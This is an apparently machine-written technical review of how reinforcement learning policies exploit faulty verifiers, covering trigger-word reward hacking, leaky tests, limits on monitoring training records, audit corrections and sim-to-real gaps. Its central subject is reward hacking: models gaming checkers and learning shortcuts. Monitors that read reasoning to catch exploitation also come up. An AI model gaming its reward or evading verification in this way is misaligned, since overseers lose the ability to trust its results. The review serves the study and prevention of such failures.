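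To find out how well this number predicts the result, they took phrases of three words that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of the untrained OLMo model's responses. They trained a separate model for each of 51 phrases. Four of them show the pattern:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
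| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread even if they start out rare, because they accompany correct arithmetic. The verifier soon accepts nearly everything, and learning levels off. A phrase with a negative conditional advantage does great harm if it is common. The model trained on "Reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and it disappeared as the model learned to answer correctly.

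A developer could estimate both numbers before training, but only for a trigger they already suspect and only if they have true verdicts for a sample of responses.

The trigger also has to work reliably. When "python" earned its false reward only 80 percent of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse. At 50 percent, the models stopped exploiting it. A verifier whose model of the domain is wrong makes the same error every time the trigger appears.

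### A tolerance on one side only

The planted error closest to a wrong physical model is a one-sided tolerance. Egashira and colleagues took the range of wrong answers that their verifier accepted around the true value and kept only the half above it or the half below it. At the start of training, the one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers than the symmetric one, but both models ended up worse when trained with it, and the effect was larger for OLMo.

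The direction of a verifier's errors matters, not just their rate. Suppose a policy's answers scatter evenly up to 5 percent on either side of the truth. A verifier that accepts anything within 10 percent of the truth accepts them all, so training doesn't push the answers in either direction. A verifier that accepts only answers from the true value up to 10 percent above it accepts half of them, but would accept them all if the policy shifted every answer up by 5 percent. This second verifier rewards consistent overestimates, even though its error rate is lower at first.

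A wrong model usually errs in one direction. A simulator that ignores air resistance, for example, always predicts that a thrown ball will land too far away and that a falling ball will hit the ground too fast. So an error rate measured before training could make such a verifier look safer than one with a wide symmetric tolerance, even though it is more harmful. The experiment also understates the problem in one respect, because its one-sided verifier always accepted the exact answer, while a simulator whose error exceeds its tolerance rejects it.

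The policy's starting ability also matters. In another test, with a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions, even symmetric tolerances caused a collapse, except for the smallest one tried, 0.01 percent. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did little to improve it. But the same model never wrote the word "python", so that trigger did not harm it.

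### When the share of false positives grows

Conditional advantage describes a trigger at the start of training, while Moya and colleagues derive a condition that applies at any point in training. They divide responses into correct, false positive and rejected. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Correct responses make up $p(1-q)$ of the total, which can fall while the reward $p$ rises. If $p$ goes from 50 to 60 percent while $q$ goes from 20 to 40 percent, the share of correct responses drops from 40 to 36 percent.

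Whether $q$ grows depends on how each group reacts to a change in the policy's parameters. A group's score $s$ is the direction of change that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest, and the length of $s$ is the rate of that rise. Writing $s_G$ for correct responses, $s_H$ for false positives and $s_N$ for rejected responses, Moya and colleagues show that $q$ grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

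They call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour false positives over correct ones. The policy then moves toward accepted errors as a side effect of learning the task. They call the second term hack bias. It reflects the reward earned by false positives the policy already produces, which makes them more likely. This term is never negative, and for given scores it increases with $q$.

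This example uses a policy with two parameters and a verifier that accepts half of the policy's responses. In the first case, correct responses depend on the first parameter and false positives depend equally strongly on the second, so $s_G = (1, 0)$ and $s_H = (0, 1)$. In the second case, both depend on the first parameter and false positives respond more strongly, so $s_G$ is unchanged and $s_H = (1.5, 0)$. In both cases, $s_N$ follows from the other values because the three probabilities must add up to one.

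| Case | $q$ | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Share of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parameters | 20% | −1.6 | 0.4 | −1.2 | shrinks |
| Separate parameters | 60% | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | grows |
| Shared parameter | 4% | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1.02 | grows |

When correct responses and false positives depend on separate parameters, training increases the ratio of the more common kind to the other, but when they depend on a shared parameter, false positives can grow even from a very small share.

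When a verifier's model is wrong, the same learned behavior can easily produce both correct answers and errors that the verifier accepts. For example, if the verifier ignores air resistance, a policy that learns the textbook formula for flight without air becomes more likely to answer correctly on slow throws, but also more likely to give answers on long throws that miss and are still accepted. If the policy already handles slow throws well, further practice with the formula mostly adds misses.

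The condition applies only to the policy's current parameters, so growth can start or stop during training. Like the rest of their analysis, it leaves out false negatives. To compute either term, a developer must know which accepted responses are wrong, and Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot determine this from the training record alone.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Zhang found that errors can repeat for hundreds of steps and do almost no measurable damage. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same 250 short programming tasks, rewarding one set of copies based on the original tests and the other based on the extra tests in the extended suite. Zhang fixed the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

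After 400 steps, the copies trained on the original tests had collected 8.37 percentage points more reward. On tasks kept out of training, they were only 0.20 points behind. Zhang had set 1.5 points in advance as the largest acceptable loss, and the statistical upper limit on the gap was 0.75 points. The share of false positives among rewarded programs stayed close to 15 percent. Zhang then ran two other model families for 800 steps and again found no growth in that share, though only one of the two comparisons was sensitive enough to rule out a modest rise.

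Part of the explanation is that when a group contains a correct program and a wrong one that passes, both earn the same reward, so training does not favour the wrong one. Only about 12 percent of the groups with any passing program contained nothing but false positives. The wrong programs also had little in common. On the task that produced them most persistently, all 55 confirmed cases were different programs. Untrained models already made the same mistakes, which suggests that the weak tests let existing errors through but did not cause training to introduce new ones.

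The errors were concentrated in certain tasks, which could be identified with little compute. Zhang drew 16 responses per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. In tasks with such failures, 45.9 percent of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1 percent in other tasks. The average result could therefore hide harm on the affected kinds of task. On held-out tasks with weak tests, the copies trained on the extra tests finished 1.6 points ahead, but another model family had a gap of similar size in the opposite direction.

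The experiments suggest that repeated false positives are fairly harmless under two conditions. Correct responses must keep earning as much reward as the wrong ones, and no single habit may earn the false reward on many questions. The leaky tests met both conditions. The "Certainly" and "python" verifiers rewarded every correct answer but failed the second condition, because they also rewarded a habit that worked on any question. The wrong answer keys that Zhu and Kang studied failed the first condition, because they rewarded wrong answers and rejected correct ones.

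Zhang's result applies to small models, short tasks and at most 800 steps. A stronger policy might find a habit that these models missed.

### From planted triggers to a wrong model

The throwing checker meets neither condition on long throws. It gives no reward for a low throw that hits, and the single habit of ignoring air resistance earns full reward on every question. If a policy picks angles evenly between 0 and 45 degrees, the checker accepts none of the hits and 11 percent of the misses, so J is −0.11. The accepted throws make up 9 percent of the total and have a conditional advantage of about −0.43. In the OLMo experiment, common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse.

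A trigger word is only a partial analogy for a wrong model. A policy can write "Certainly" and still give the right answer, but outside the verifier's domain of validity an answer often cannot be both correct and accepted, so each error there may do more damage. A wrong model also produces false negatives, not just false positives. Egashira and colleagues tested several combinations of the two. Most had little effect, but OLMo collapsed completely when the verifier rejected correct answers in English and accepted wrong ones containing "Certainly".

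Matching a physics checker is harder than producing a trigger word, because the policy must first learn some physics. In the arithmetic task, triggers that were hard to hit did less harm. When the verifier accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range, the models seldom managed to exploit it, and most runs were only delayed. This protection may not last when the verifier's model of the domain is wrong, since training rewards the policy for getting better at the checker's calculation.

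The largest difference is that a trigger word works on every question, while a mismatch affects only questions outside the domain of validity. In the test set of 950 slow throws and 50 long ones, J is close to 1 for slow throws and negative for long ones. Training would probably produce a policy that throws well at short range and misses every distant target, with about 95 percent of its throws correct. Unlike the "python" models, it would show no obvious sign of collapse. None of these experiments trained a policy on a real mismatch of this kind, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

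## What the reward data cannot show

The researchers who planted errors in a verifier also had a perfect one, so they could see correctness fall while the reward rose. A developer who trains a policy against a physics simulator or a tax program usually has only the imperfect verifier and the training data. Moya and colleagues prove that these data alone cannot show whether the verifier accepts wrong answers, or which ones, and cannot guarantee a safe way to remove those answers.

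### Two throws that earn the same reward

Their argument concerns the training record. It holds every question, response and verdict, the policy's parameters and probabilities at every step, and anything a program could compute from these. They define it this generously so that better logging could not change the result. The argument has four premises:

- Apart from the verifier's verdicts, the record has no information about which responses are correct.
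- The questions, the verifier, the starting policy and the training procedure do not depend on which accepted responses are correct.
- The verifier never rejects a correct response.
- Any of the accepted responses could be wrong.

A small example shows what follows. Suppose the throwing checker again judges throws at 30 metres per second toward a target 60 metres away, but this time there is no air, so its formula describes the flight exactly. It accepts a low throw at 20.4 degrees and a high throw at 69.6 degrees, because both carry 60 metres. The low throw rises to about 6 metres and the high one to about 40. The checker's model contains no obstacles, but the real place may have some:

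| Throw | Checker | Open field | Hall with a roof at 30 m | Field with a 10 m wall halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.4° | accepts | hits | hits | misses |
| 69.6° | accepts | hits | misses | hits |

Two training runs, one for the open field and one for the hall, start with the same policy and use the same random draws. If the first response is the high throw, the checker accepts it in both runs, although in the hall the ball would hit the roof. Both records now contain the same question, response and verdict. The training procedure uses only the record, so it makes the same update in both runs, and the two policies remain identical. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the records never differ. Any program that monitors them must therefore give the same result in both runs, either raising a false alarm for the field or missing the checker's error in the hall.

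This proves the limit on detection. Even if the random draws vary, the monitor raises an alarm equally often in both places. A monitor that catches the false positives in 90 percent of runs in the hall also raises a false alarm in 90 percent of runs in the field.

Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong does not help identify them. The high throw is wrong in the hall and the low throw is wrong in the field with the wall, yet the records are again identical. Any conclusion a monitor draws from them about the high throw is therefore right in one place and wrong in the other. The monitor's probabilities of error in the two places add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more.

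The third limit applies to methods that change the training itself. Ideally, a correction would make false positives less probable without making correct responses less probable, which Moya and colleagues call selective control. In the hall, it would have to lower the probability of the high throw but not the low one, and in the field with the wall it would have to do the reverse. A method that uses only the record makes the same correction in both places, so it cannot guarantee selective control.

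This limit also applies to the usual penalties that keep a policy from changing too much. A penalty for drifting from a reference copy restricts how common false positives can become, but it also restricts drift that improves the policy. Moya and colleagues instead penalized the length of the reward gradient, in a simulated task where they could swap the labels of correct responses and false positives. Under one labelling, training was never selective without the penalty and was selective less than a quarter of the time with the strongest penalty. Under the other, it was always selective without the penalty and never selective with the strongest penalty.

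### How much depends on the premises

Real verifiers do reject correct responses. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) examined 307,420 verdicts from four widely used verifiers by rewriting answers in mathematically equivalent forms. Any rejection of a rewritten correct answer must be a false negative.

Without the premise that this never happens, the reward data can show even less, because more worlds are possible, including all those in the proof. For example, the checker's verdicts on the throws at 20.4 and 27.4 degrees are both right in a vacuum and both wrong in air. The record is the same in either case, so a developer cannot tell from it whether training is moving the throws toward the target or away from it.

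The premise that any accepted response could be wrong assumes more than the other three. Moya and colleagues point out that their limits apply to guarantees across all possible worlds, and that a monitor may still succeed on a particular task. For example, anyone who knows that the ball flies through air can rule out a vacuum, and looking at the hall is enough to see that it has a roof.

The proof rules out several remedies that a developer might otherwise try, such as longer runs, more verdicts from the same verifier, closer study of the reward curves, or a better penalty. This makes it useful even though it is short and one could object that the conclusion is built into the premises, since a record without independent information about correctness cannot supply any.

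In an experiment with access rules, Arunkumar and colleagues found that checking only the final decision was no better than chance at ranking a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one, with an error rate of 50.4 percent. They could follow the gap between reward and correctness during training only because an exact verifier also scored every response.

### Corrupted reward channels

An older result has a similar proof. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that move between states and observe a reward in each one. In some states the observed reward differs from the true one. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum observed reward. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's failure by its regret, the true reward it misses compared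 with an ideal agent that knows which world it is in.

For every possible world they construct a mirror world. A state with true reward $r$ has true reward $1-r$ in the mirror world, and the corruption there differs in exactly the way that keeps the observed rewards the same. An agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and whatever true reward it gains in one, it loses in the other. If every combination of true reward and corruption is possible, then for any agent $\pi$

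$$\text{Reg}(\pi) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi'} \text{Reg}(\pi')$$

where $\text{Reg}$ is the regret in the worst possible world. No agent can do more than twice as well as the worst one by this measure. This "no free lunch" theorem does not need the premise about false negatives, because the mirror world also makes good states look bad.

An agent could treat the observed reward as evidence about the true reward instead of maximizing it directly. Everitt and colleagues prove that this can fail almost as badly as possible, even when at most two states are corrupt and high true rewards are common. The agent doesn't know which states are corrupt, so it settles on the observed reward that seems the best sign of a high true reward, and a corrupt state may have that same observed reward.

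They also found ways around this limit, each of which adds information or an assumption. Designers can provide safe states, where they have ensured that the reward is correct. They can also let the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If at most $q$ states give corrupt reports and more than $2q$ states report on the shower, the majority is right.

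An audit serves the same purpose for a verifier as a safe state. Majority voting is less promising. It suits faulty sensors because their errors depend on where the robot is, not on what it asks about. Errors from a wrong model depend on the question, so verifiers that share the model make the same errors and voting cannot remove them.

Quantilisation is another remedy, and it requires no new data. The agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward is above some threshold, rather than choosing the state with the highest. If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, its average regret is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles, in which one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. When the grid also had four good tiles worth 0.9 each, a standard learning agent earned an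 average true reward of 0.01, while quantilising agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one good tile, the best quantilising agent earned 0.38.

Quantilisation depends on good options outnumbering bad ones among those with a high observed reward. In air, every low throw that the checker accepts at 60 metres misses, so choosing among them at random doesn't help.

### Information from outside the record

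A language model has usually learned about air resistance from text before training with the throwing checker begins. A monitor based on such a model can compare a response with what the model has learned about physics, and so rule out some of the possibilities that the reward data leave open. But this knowledge may be wrong, and it is probably most limited for unusual legal cases and new materials, where developers most need a verifier.

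The record includes the policy's written reasoning, but a monitor needs an outside assumption about how that reasoning relates to correctness. If the policy writes that the checker ignores air and that it will therefore answer 20.4 degrees, the exploit is obvious. But a policy that has learned the formula for flight without air writes a derivation with nothing suspicious in it. Reading the reasoning is therefore better for catching deliberate exploitation than for catching a mistake the policy shares with the verifier.

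A second verifier can help if it makes different assumptions. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied tasks in which a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. A verifier that checks only the labels will accept a response that lists each example's label without giving a rule, and training against this verifier taught models to use such shortcuts. A second verifier also tests the response on a logically equivalent version of the task, where a real rule still works but a list does not. Training with this verifier eliminated the shortcuts.

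*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that language-model verifiers judged a fixed set of mathematical answers much more accurately than rule-based ones, but that policies learned to exploit the language models during training. Different verifiers may also share a fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that even strong language models grading by a written list of criteria favoured responses that graders without the list rated worse overall. The method in *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) allows for such correlated verdicts and can accept a response, appeal to a second verifier, or abstain.

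The most direct check is to measure what actually happens. One real throw at 20.4 degrees that lands at 48 metres rules out every world in which that throw hits. But measurements can be slow and expensive. Checking a crystal may require making the material, and checking a disputed rule may require waiting for a court to decide. Several remedies therefore get true verdicts for only some of the responses.

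### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues designed a correction based on audits of accepted responses. In their language-model experiment, each training step works as follows:

1. The policy produces responses, the verifier judges them, and the trainer computes the usual update.
2. An auditor checks each accepted response with probability $\rho$.
3. From the false positives that the auditor finds, the trainer estimates $h$, the gradient of the probability of false positives. It points in the direction that makes them more common fastest. Each one counts $1/\rho$ times, to make up for those that the auditor did not check.
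4. From the verifier's rewards, the trainer estimates $g$, the gradient of the probability of acceptance.
5. The trainer removes the part of $h$ that lies along $g$. This is the projection, and it leaves

$$v = h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g$$

6. The trainer applies the usual update and then moves the parameters against $v$, by at least the length of that update.

The projection protects correct responses. The same parameter change often makes both correct responses and false positives more common, so moving directly against $h$ could suppress both. Suppose a policy has two parameters, the gradient for correct responses is $(2, -1)$ and the gradient for false positives is $h = (2, 1)$. If the verifier has no false negatives, the gradient for acceptance is the sum of these two, so $g = (4, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$.

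| Change in parameters | Effect on correct responses | Effect on false positives | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual update, $g$ | +8 | +8 | +16 |
| Against $h$ | −3 | −5 | −8 |
| Against $v$ | +1 | −1 | 0 |

These are rates of change, which hold for very small steps. Moving against $v$ leaves acceptance unchanged, so correct responses gain exactly what false positives lose. The usual update raises false positives at a rate of 8, so the correction here must subtract more than $8v$ to make them rarer. Moya and colleagues prove that a sufficiently strong correction achieves selective control if the audits cover all the false positives that the policy produces. Partial coverage can also work, as long as the audited false positives point the correction in the right direction.

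The first test of the method used contextual bandits, which are simple tasks where the policy chooses from a fixed list of responses to each prompt. Each of the eight prompts had 16 correct responses, 16 false positives and 16 rejected responses, and the policy was a small neural network. Ordinary training and training with the gradient penalty both made false positives more common. Moving against $h$ without the projection initially made both false positives and correct responses rarer. The projected correction made false positives rarer and correct responses more common. In a further test, the auditor could check only a fixed part of the list. False positives remained common when that part was small and fell to nearly zero as it grew.

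In the language-model test, the small model Qwen2-0.5B was trained to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a given table. The verifier checked only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct last pair, so copying the hint earned full reward. Training lasted 20 rounds, with 16 responses in each. The results table gives averages on test questions over five runs.

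| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Usual updates only | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Correction without projection | all | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | all | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Correction without projection | a quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | a quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

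Most of the benefit came from the audits, not the projection. With full auditing, the projected correction was ahead after five rounds, with 85.0 percent correct compared with 65.6 percent, but it ended no higher. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took 72 audits per run instead of 293. The task was easy for audits, though, because the hint gave the model one obvious habit to unlearn. A verifier with a wrong model might accept many kinds of wrong answer.

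The way a trainer uses true verdicts also matters. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic with a learned reward and true verdicts for some of the responses. When the true verdicts were correctly weighted, checking 5 percent of responses gave 98.1 percent accuracy, compared with 98.2 percent when every response was checked. Substituting true verdicts for the learned reward without any correction gave 32.0 percent accuracy with 5 percent of responses checked and 44.8 percent with 20 percent checked. The checking rates exclude 4,096 labels used to set up the learned reward. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) similarly found that the reward given to a false positive after an audit catches it matters as much as the choice of responses to audit.

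False negatives, correct responses that the verifier rejects, weaken the projected correction, even though they strengthen the limits that motivated it. Moya and colleagues note that total correctness can fall while false positives become rarer, if rejected correct responses decline faster than accepted correct responses increase. With the throwing checker, an auditor who examines the throw at 20.4 degrees in air finds a miss but never examines the hit at 27.4 degrees, because the checker rejected it. The correction therefore has no good low throw to promote. To find such errors, an auditor must check rejected responses too.

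### Alternating with a true verifier

In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, replacing the faulty verifier with the true one for a single training step at regular intervals. When the faulty verifier had caused a plateau, using the true verifier in one step out of ten repaired most of the damage. When it had caused a collapse, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the true verifier in every other step.

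In most cases the models kept the trigger behaviour and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Once they did, the faulty verifier accepted every response, so the models learned only from the true verifier's steps.

No such combination exists for a low throw at 60 metres in air. If the true verifier judges one step in ten, the miss at 20.4 degrees earns an average reward of 0.9 and the hit at 27.4 degrees earns 0.1. At one step in two, both earn 0.5, so the hit earns more only if the true verifier judges more than half of the steps. On a 10-metre throw, where the checker is almost always right, the same true verdicts would add very little. A developer who knew where the checker stopped being reliable could save the true verifier for questions beyond that point.

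## Systematic distortion: policies trained in inaccurate simulators

Roboticists have worked with inaccurate physical models for more than two decades. Training on a real robot is slow and expensive and wears out the machine, so they often train a policy in a simulator and then copy it to the robot. Because the same policy runs in both, they can measure how much its performance on the robot differs from its performance in the simulator.

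The simulator serves as the verifier. At each step the policy chooses an action, such as a movement of the gripper, and the simulator computes how the robot and nearby objects move next. A rule then checks the simulated result. In *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), a paper on training robot arms to assemble parts, an attempt counts as a success if the part's simulated orientation, sideways position and depth are all within set limits.

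Prabhudesai and colleagues trained language models on mechanics problems, using a simulator to supply the answers. A robot's simulator also produces every situation the policy encounters, so if it simulates the first contact between gripper and object incorrectly, every later step starts from an incorrect state.

Training needs no information about the simulator's errors to exploit them. A policy tries many behaviours, and some earn more reward than they should because they look better in simulation than they really are.

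### Why the best simulated score is too high

Suppose two policies both have a true value of 0, and a simulator independently scores each of them +1 or −1 with equal chance, so each score is right on average. A developer who picks the policy with the higher score sees −1 only if both scores are −1, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise sees +1. The expected best score is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, although both policies are worth 0. With ten policies, it rises to 0.998, because the chance that all ten score −1 is only 1 in 1,024.

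Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overestimate the simulation optimization bias. In their setting, nobody knows the exact values of the simulator's parameters $\xi$, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays. The trainer draws $n$ sets of values from a probability distribution and gives a policy with parameters $\theta$ the average score

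$$\hat U_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U(\theta, \xi_i)$$

where $U(\theta, \xi_i)$ is the total reward that the policy can expect in the simulator with the values $\xi_i$. If $U(\theta)$ is the average over the whole distribution, the bias is

$$b = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta'} \hat U_n(\theta')\right] - \max_{\theta} U(\theta) \geq 0$$

The quantity $b$ is never negative. For any fixed policy $\theta$, the policy that scores highest on the sample scores at least as well as $\theta$, so $\max_{\theta'} \hat U_n(\theta') \geq \hat U_n(\theta)$. Averaging both sides over all possible samples turns the right side into $U(\theta)$, because a fixed policy's score is right on average. This averaged inequality holds for every $\theta$, including the truly best one, so the first term of $b$ is at least as large as the second.

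More samples shrink the bias. If we average two independent scores for each of the two policies, the expected best score falls from 0.5 to 0.375. With ten policies and 100 scores each, it is about 0.15. Muratore and colleagues use an estimate of the remaining shortfall to decide when to stop training. Policies trained this way worked on two real balancing machines without further training.

This reasoning assumes that the real world is drawn from the same distribution as the sampled worlds. If a policy scores 0.5 too high in every sampled world, averaging over more of them doesn't reduce that error.

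### Wrong parameters and missing mechanisms

Domain randomization means training a policy over a range of simulated worlds. Before each attempt, the trainer draws new values for quantities such as mass, friction or delay, so the policy earns a high average reward only if it performs well across the whole range. Developers can randomize images too. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), Tobin and colleagues varied the textures, lighting and camera positions in synthetic pictures in 2017. A detector trained only on these pictures located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

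Randomization works well against a wrong parameter, provided the range includes the true value. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) describes a case where the true mass was 2.0 but the range, centred on a poor estimate, ran only from 0.5 to 1.5. Measuring the mass would help more there than randomizing it. Wide ranges also have a drawback. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) found that more randomization made a racing policy more robust but also more cautious, which limited its performance.

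A simulator can also be wrong because it leaves out a mechanism. Muratore and colleagues illustrate their theory with a catapult on either Mars or Venus. Their formula makes the height of a shot proportional to the square of the spring's stretch, and a trainer could randomize the gravity, the spring's stiffness and its initial extension. But the formula omits air resistance, and the air at the surface of Venus is more than fifty times as dense as on Earth. With drag, height grows more slowly than the square of the stretch, so no choice of these three values gives the right height for every shot. For the same reason, increasing gravity to correct the long throws in the ball-throwing example would make the short ones wrong.

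*World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that randomization varies only the parameters of a physics engine, and that the engine's structure may also be wrong, for example because it treats all bodies as rigid. Some methods automatically adjust the parameters' ranges during training, but another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), points out that they do this only for parameters someone has chosen to randomize.

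Randomization may still help a little when the simulator lacks a mechanism, because a cautious policy can tolerate some unmodelled forces. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* predicts that wide randomization ranges are most useful in this case, though its own experiments had no missing mechanism. *SPiDR* (2025) shows that randomization does not guarantee safety. It constructs a task in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, yet for any mix of simulators, the policy with the highest reward breaks a safety limit in the real environment.

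Small errors can matter because they accumulate. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, state a standard result called the simulation lemma:

$$U_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{sim}}) \geq U_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - 2H^2\epsilon$$

Here $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ is the best policy in the simulator and $\pi^*$ is the best in reality. The task has $H$ steps with a reward of at most 1 each, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any event in the next step. With 50 steps and $\epsilon = 0.001$, using $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ in reality loses at most 5 of 50 possible points. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is all 50 points, so it guarantees nothing.

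Wagenmaker and colleagues study the case where no setting of the simulator's parameters matches reality. They trained a policy in simulation to push a puck, and it failed in all six trials on a real robot arm. They then used the simulator only to train policies that push the puck in many different ways. These policies collected data on the real arm, and a policy trained on that data succeeded in all six trials. The simulator was accurate enough for finding useful experiments, even though it was too inaccurate for judging whether a policy would succeed at the task.

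### Friction and contact

*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traces a failed transfer to static friction missing from the simulation. The six-legged robot it studies, Saturn Lite, has waterproof joints with seals that resist movement. The usual randomization covers viscous friction, which is proportional to a joint's speed, but leaves out static friction, which the paper models as a constant force against the direction of movement. Viscous friction approaches zero as a joint slows, so increasing it cannot replace static friction when the joint is almost still.

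Static friction in the joint they measured was only 0.98 percent of the maximum torque, though this was higher than the 0.13 percent in the Go1, a widely used four-legged robot. They tried three ways of training and tested each policy in a second simulator, Webots, and on the robot.

| Training | In Webots | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Usual randomization | Best performance | Walks backward, falls when walking forward |
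| Motor model learned from real data | Abnormal movement, then failure | Walks forward unsteadily, cannot climb stairs |
| Randomization with static friction | Jitters and jumps, but manages stairs | Walks stably and climbs stairs |

Hu and colleagues describe their results instead of reporting success rates, but the reversal is clear, since the policy that did best in the Webots simulator could not walk forward in reality. Once they had added the missing term, they could treat its size as an ordinary parameter and randomize it from zero to 1.2 times the measured value.

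*A Balanced Data Diet* gives numbers for both simulation and reality. Its policies control a robot arm from camera images, and they ran on the real arm without having been trained on any real data.

| Task | Simulated success | Real success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screwing a nut onto a bolt | 89.1% | 37.5% (18 of 48) | 51.6 points |
| Inserting a rod into a hole | 93.4% | 61.2% (30 of 49) | 32.1 points |
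| Fitting a gear between two others | 96.4% | 94.0% (47 of 50) | 2.4 points |

Errors in simulated contact explain part of the difference. A friction coefficient is the sideways force that a contact can resist divided by the force pressing the surfaces together. OmniReset, the system this work builds on, set the coefficient of the gripper's pads to 100. A pad pressing with 1 newton could then resist 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram object, so almost any grasp held in simulation, however implausible. *A Balanced Data Diet* identifies this as a significant source of failed transfers and uses a coefficient of 2. Even with the lower coefficient, policies that took a clean grasp and inserted the part directly transferred better than policies that exploited the simulated contact. The table cannot separate the effect of contact errors from that of errors in the simulated camera images.

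One failure came from the reward, which accepted a nut in only one orientation even though it fits a bolt either way up. On the real arm, the policy kept dropping the nut onto the bolt and flipping it. The researchers suspected that this false negative was the cause. After they removed it and adjusted the scale of the arm's movements, the policy completed the task.

The way a physics engine computes contact matters, as well as its parameter values. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison of two engines in which the error in an object's position and orientation was almost three times as large with one as with the other. It also cites an experiment in which the success rate of real assembly rose from 0 to 50 percent when the simulator modeled the timing of the robot's movements more realistically.

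### The gap and the ranking

Wong and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap of a policy $\pi$ as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \psi_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

where $\psi$ is a measure of performance, such as the success rate. For the nut and bolt, the gap is 51.6 points. A large gap does not make a simulator useless, though, because developers often need it only to choose between policies.

Suppose three policies succeed in 60, 50 and 40 percent of real attempts. A simulator that scores them at 90, 80 and 70 overestimates each by 30 points but ranks them correctly. If another simulator scores them at 52, 55 and 45, it is off by at most 8 points but ranks the second policy first. Group-relative training also depends on comparisons, so an error that raises every score equally cancels out.

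Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, measured how well a simulator predicts such comparisons. They scanned a laboratory room into Habitat, a navigation simulator, and ran nine policies in the simulator and on a real wheeled robot. They then computed the correlation between the simulated and real scores, which they call the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient. It is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

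The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, and the policies had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot stops when it touches a wall. With sliding turned off in the test simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844. On a score that also rewards short routes, the number of policy pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36.

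The improved figure is probably somewhat too high. Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 simulator settings by the correlation each gave on the same nine policies, which can cause the same upward bias as choosing the best policy by its simulated score. They also kept the policies fixed, and further training against the simulator could lead to a new exploit.

A linear correlation can also be high when the simulator misorders two good policies. *SimFoundry* (2026) therefore adds a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real success rate between that policy and any policy the simulator misorders with it, then averages these gaps over all policies. The second simulator above swaps the policies with real success rates of 60 and 50 percent, so its violation is (10 + 10 + 0)/3, or 6.7 percentage points.

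Even in recent simulators, agreement with real results varies by task. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96 on general manipulation tasks but 0.74 over all tasks. A correct ranking of policies is also not enough for a developer who must decide whether a robot is safe to use, because the best policy may still fall too often. To find that out, the developer needs to know the gap between simulated and real performance or test the robot in the real world.

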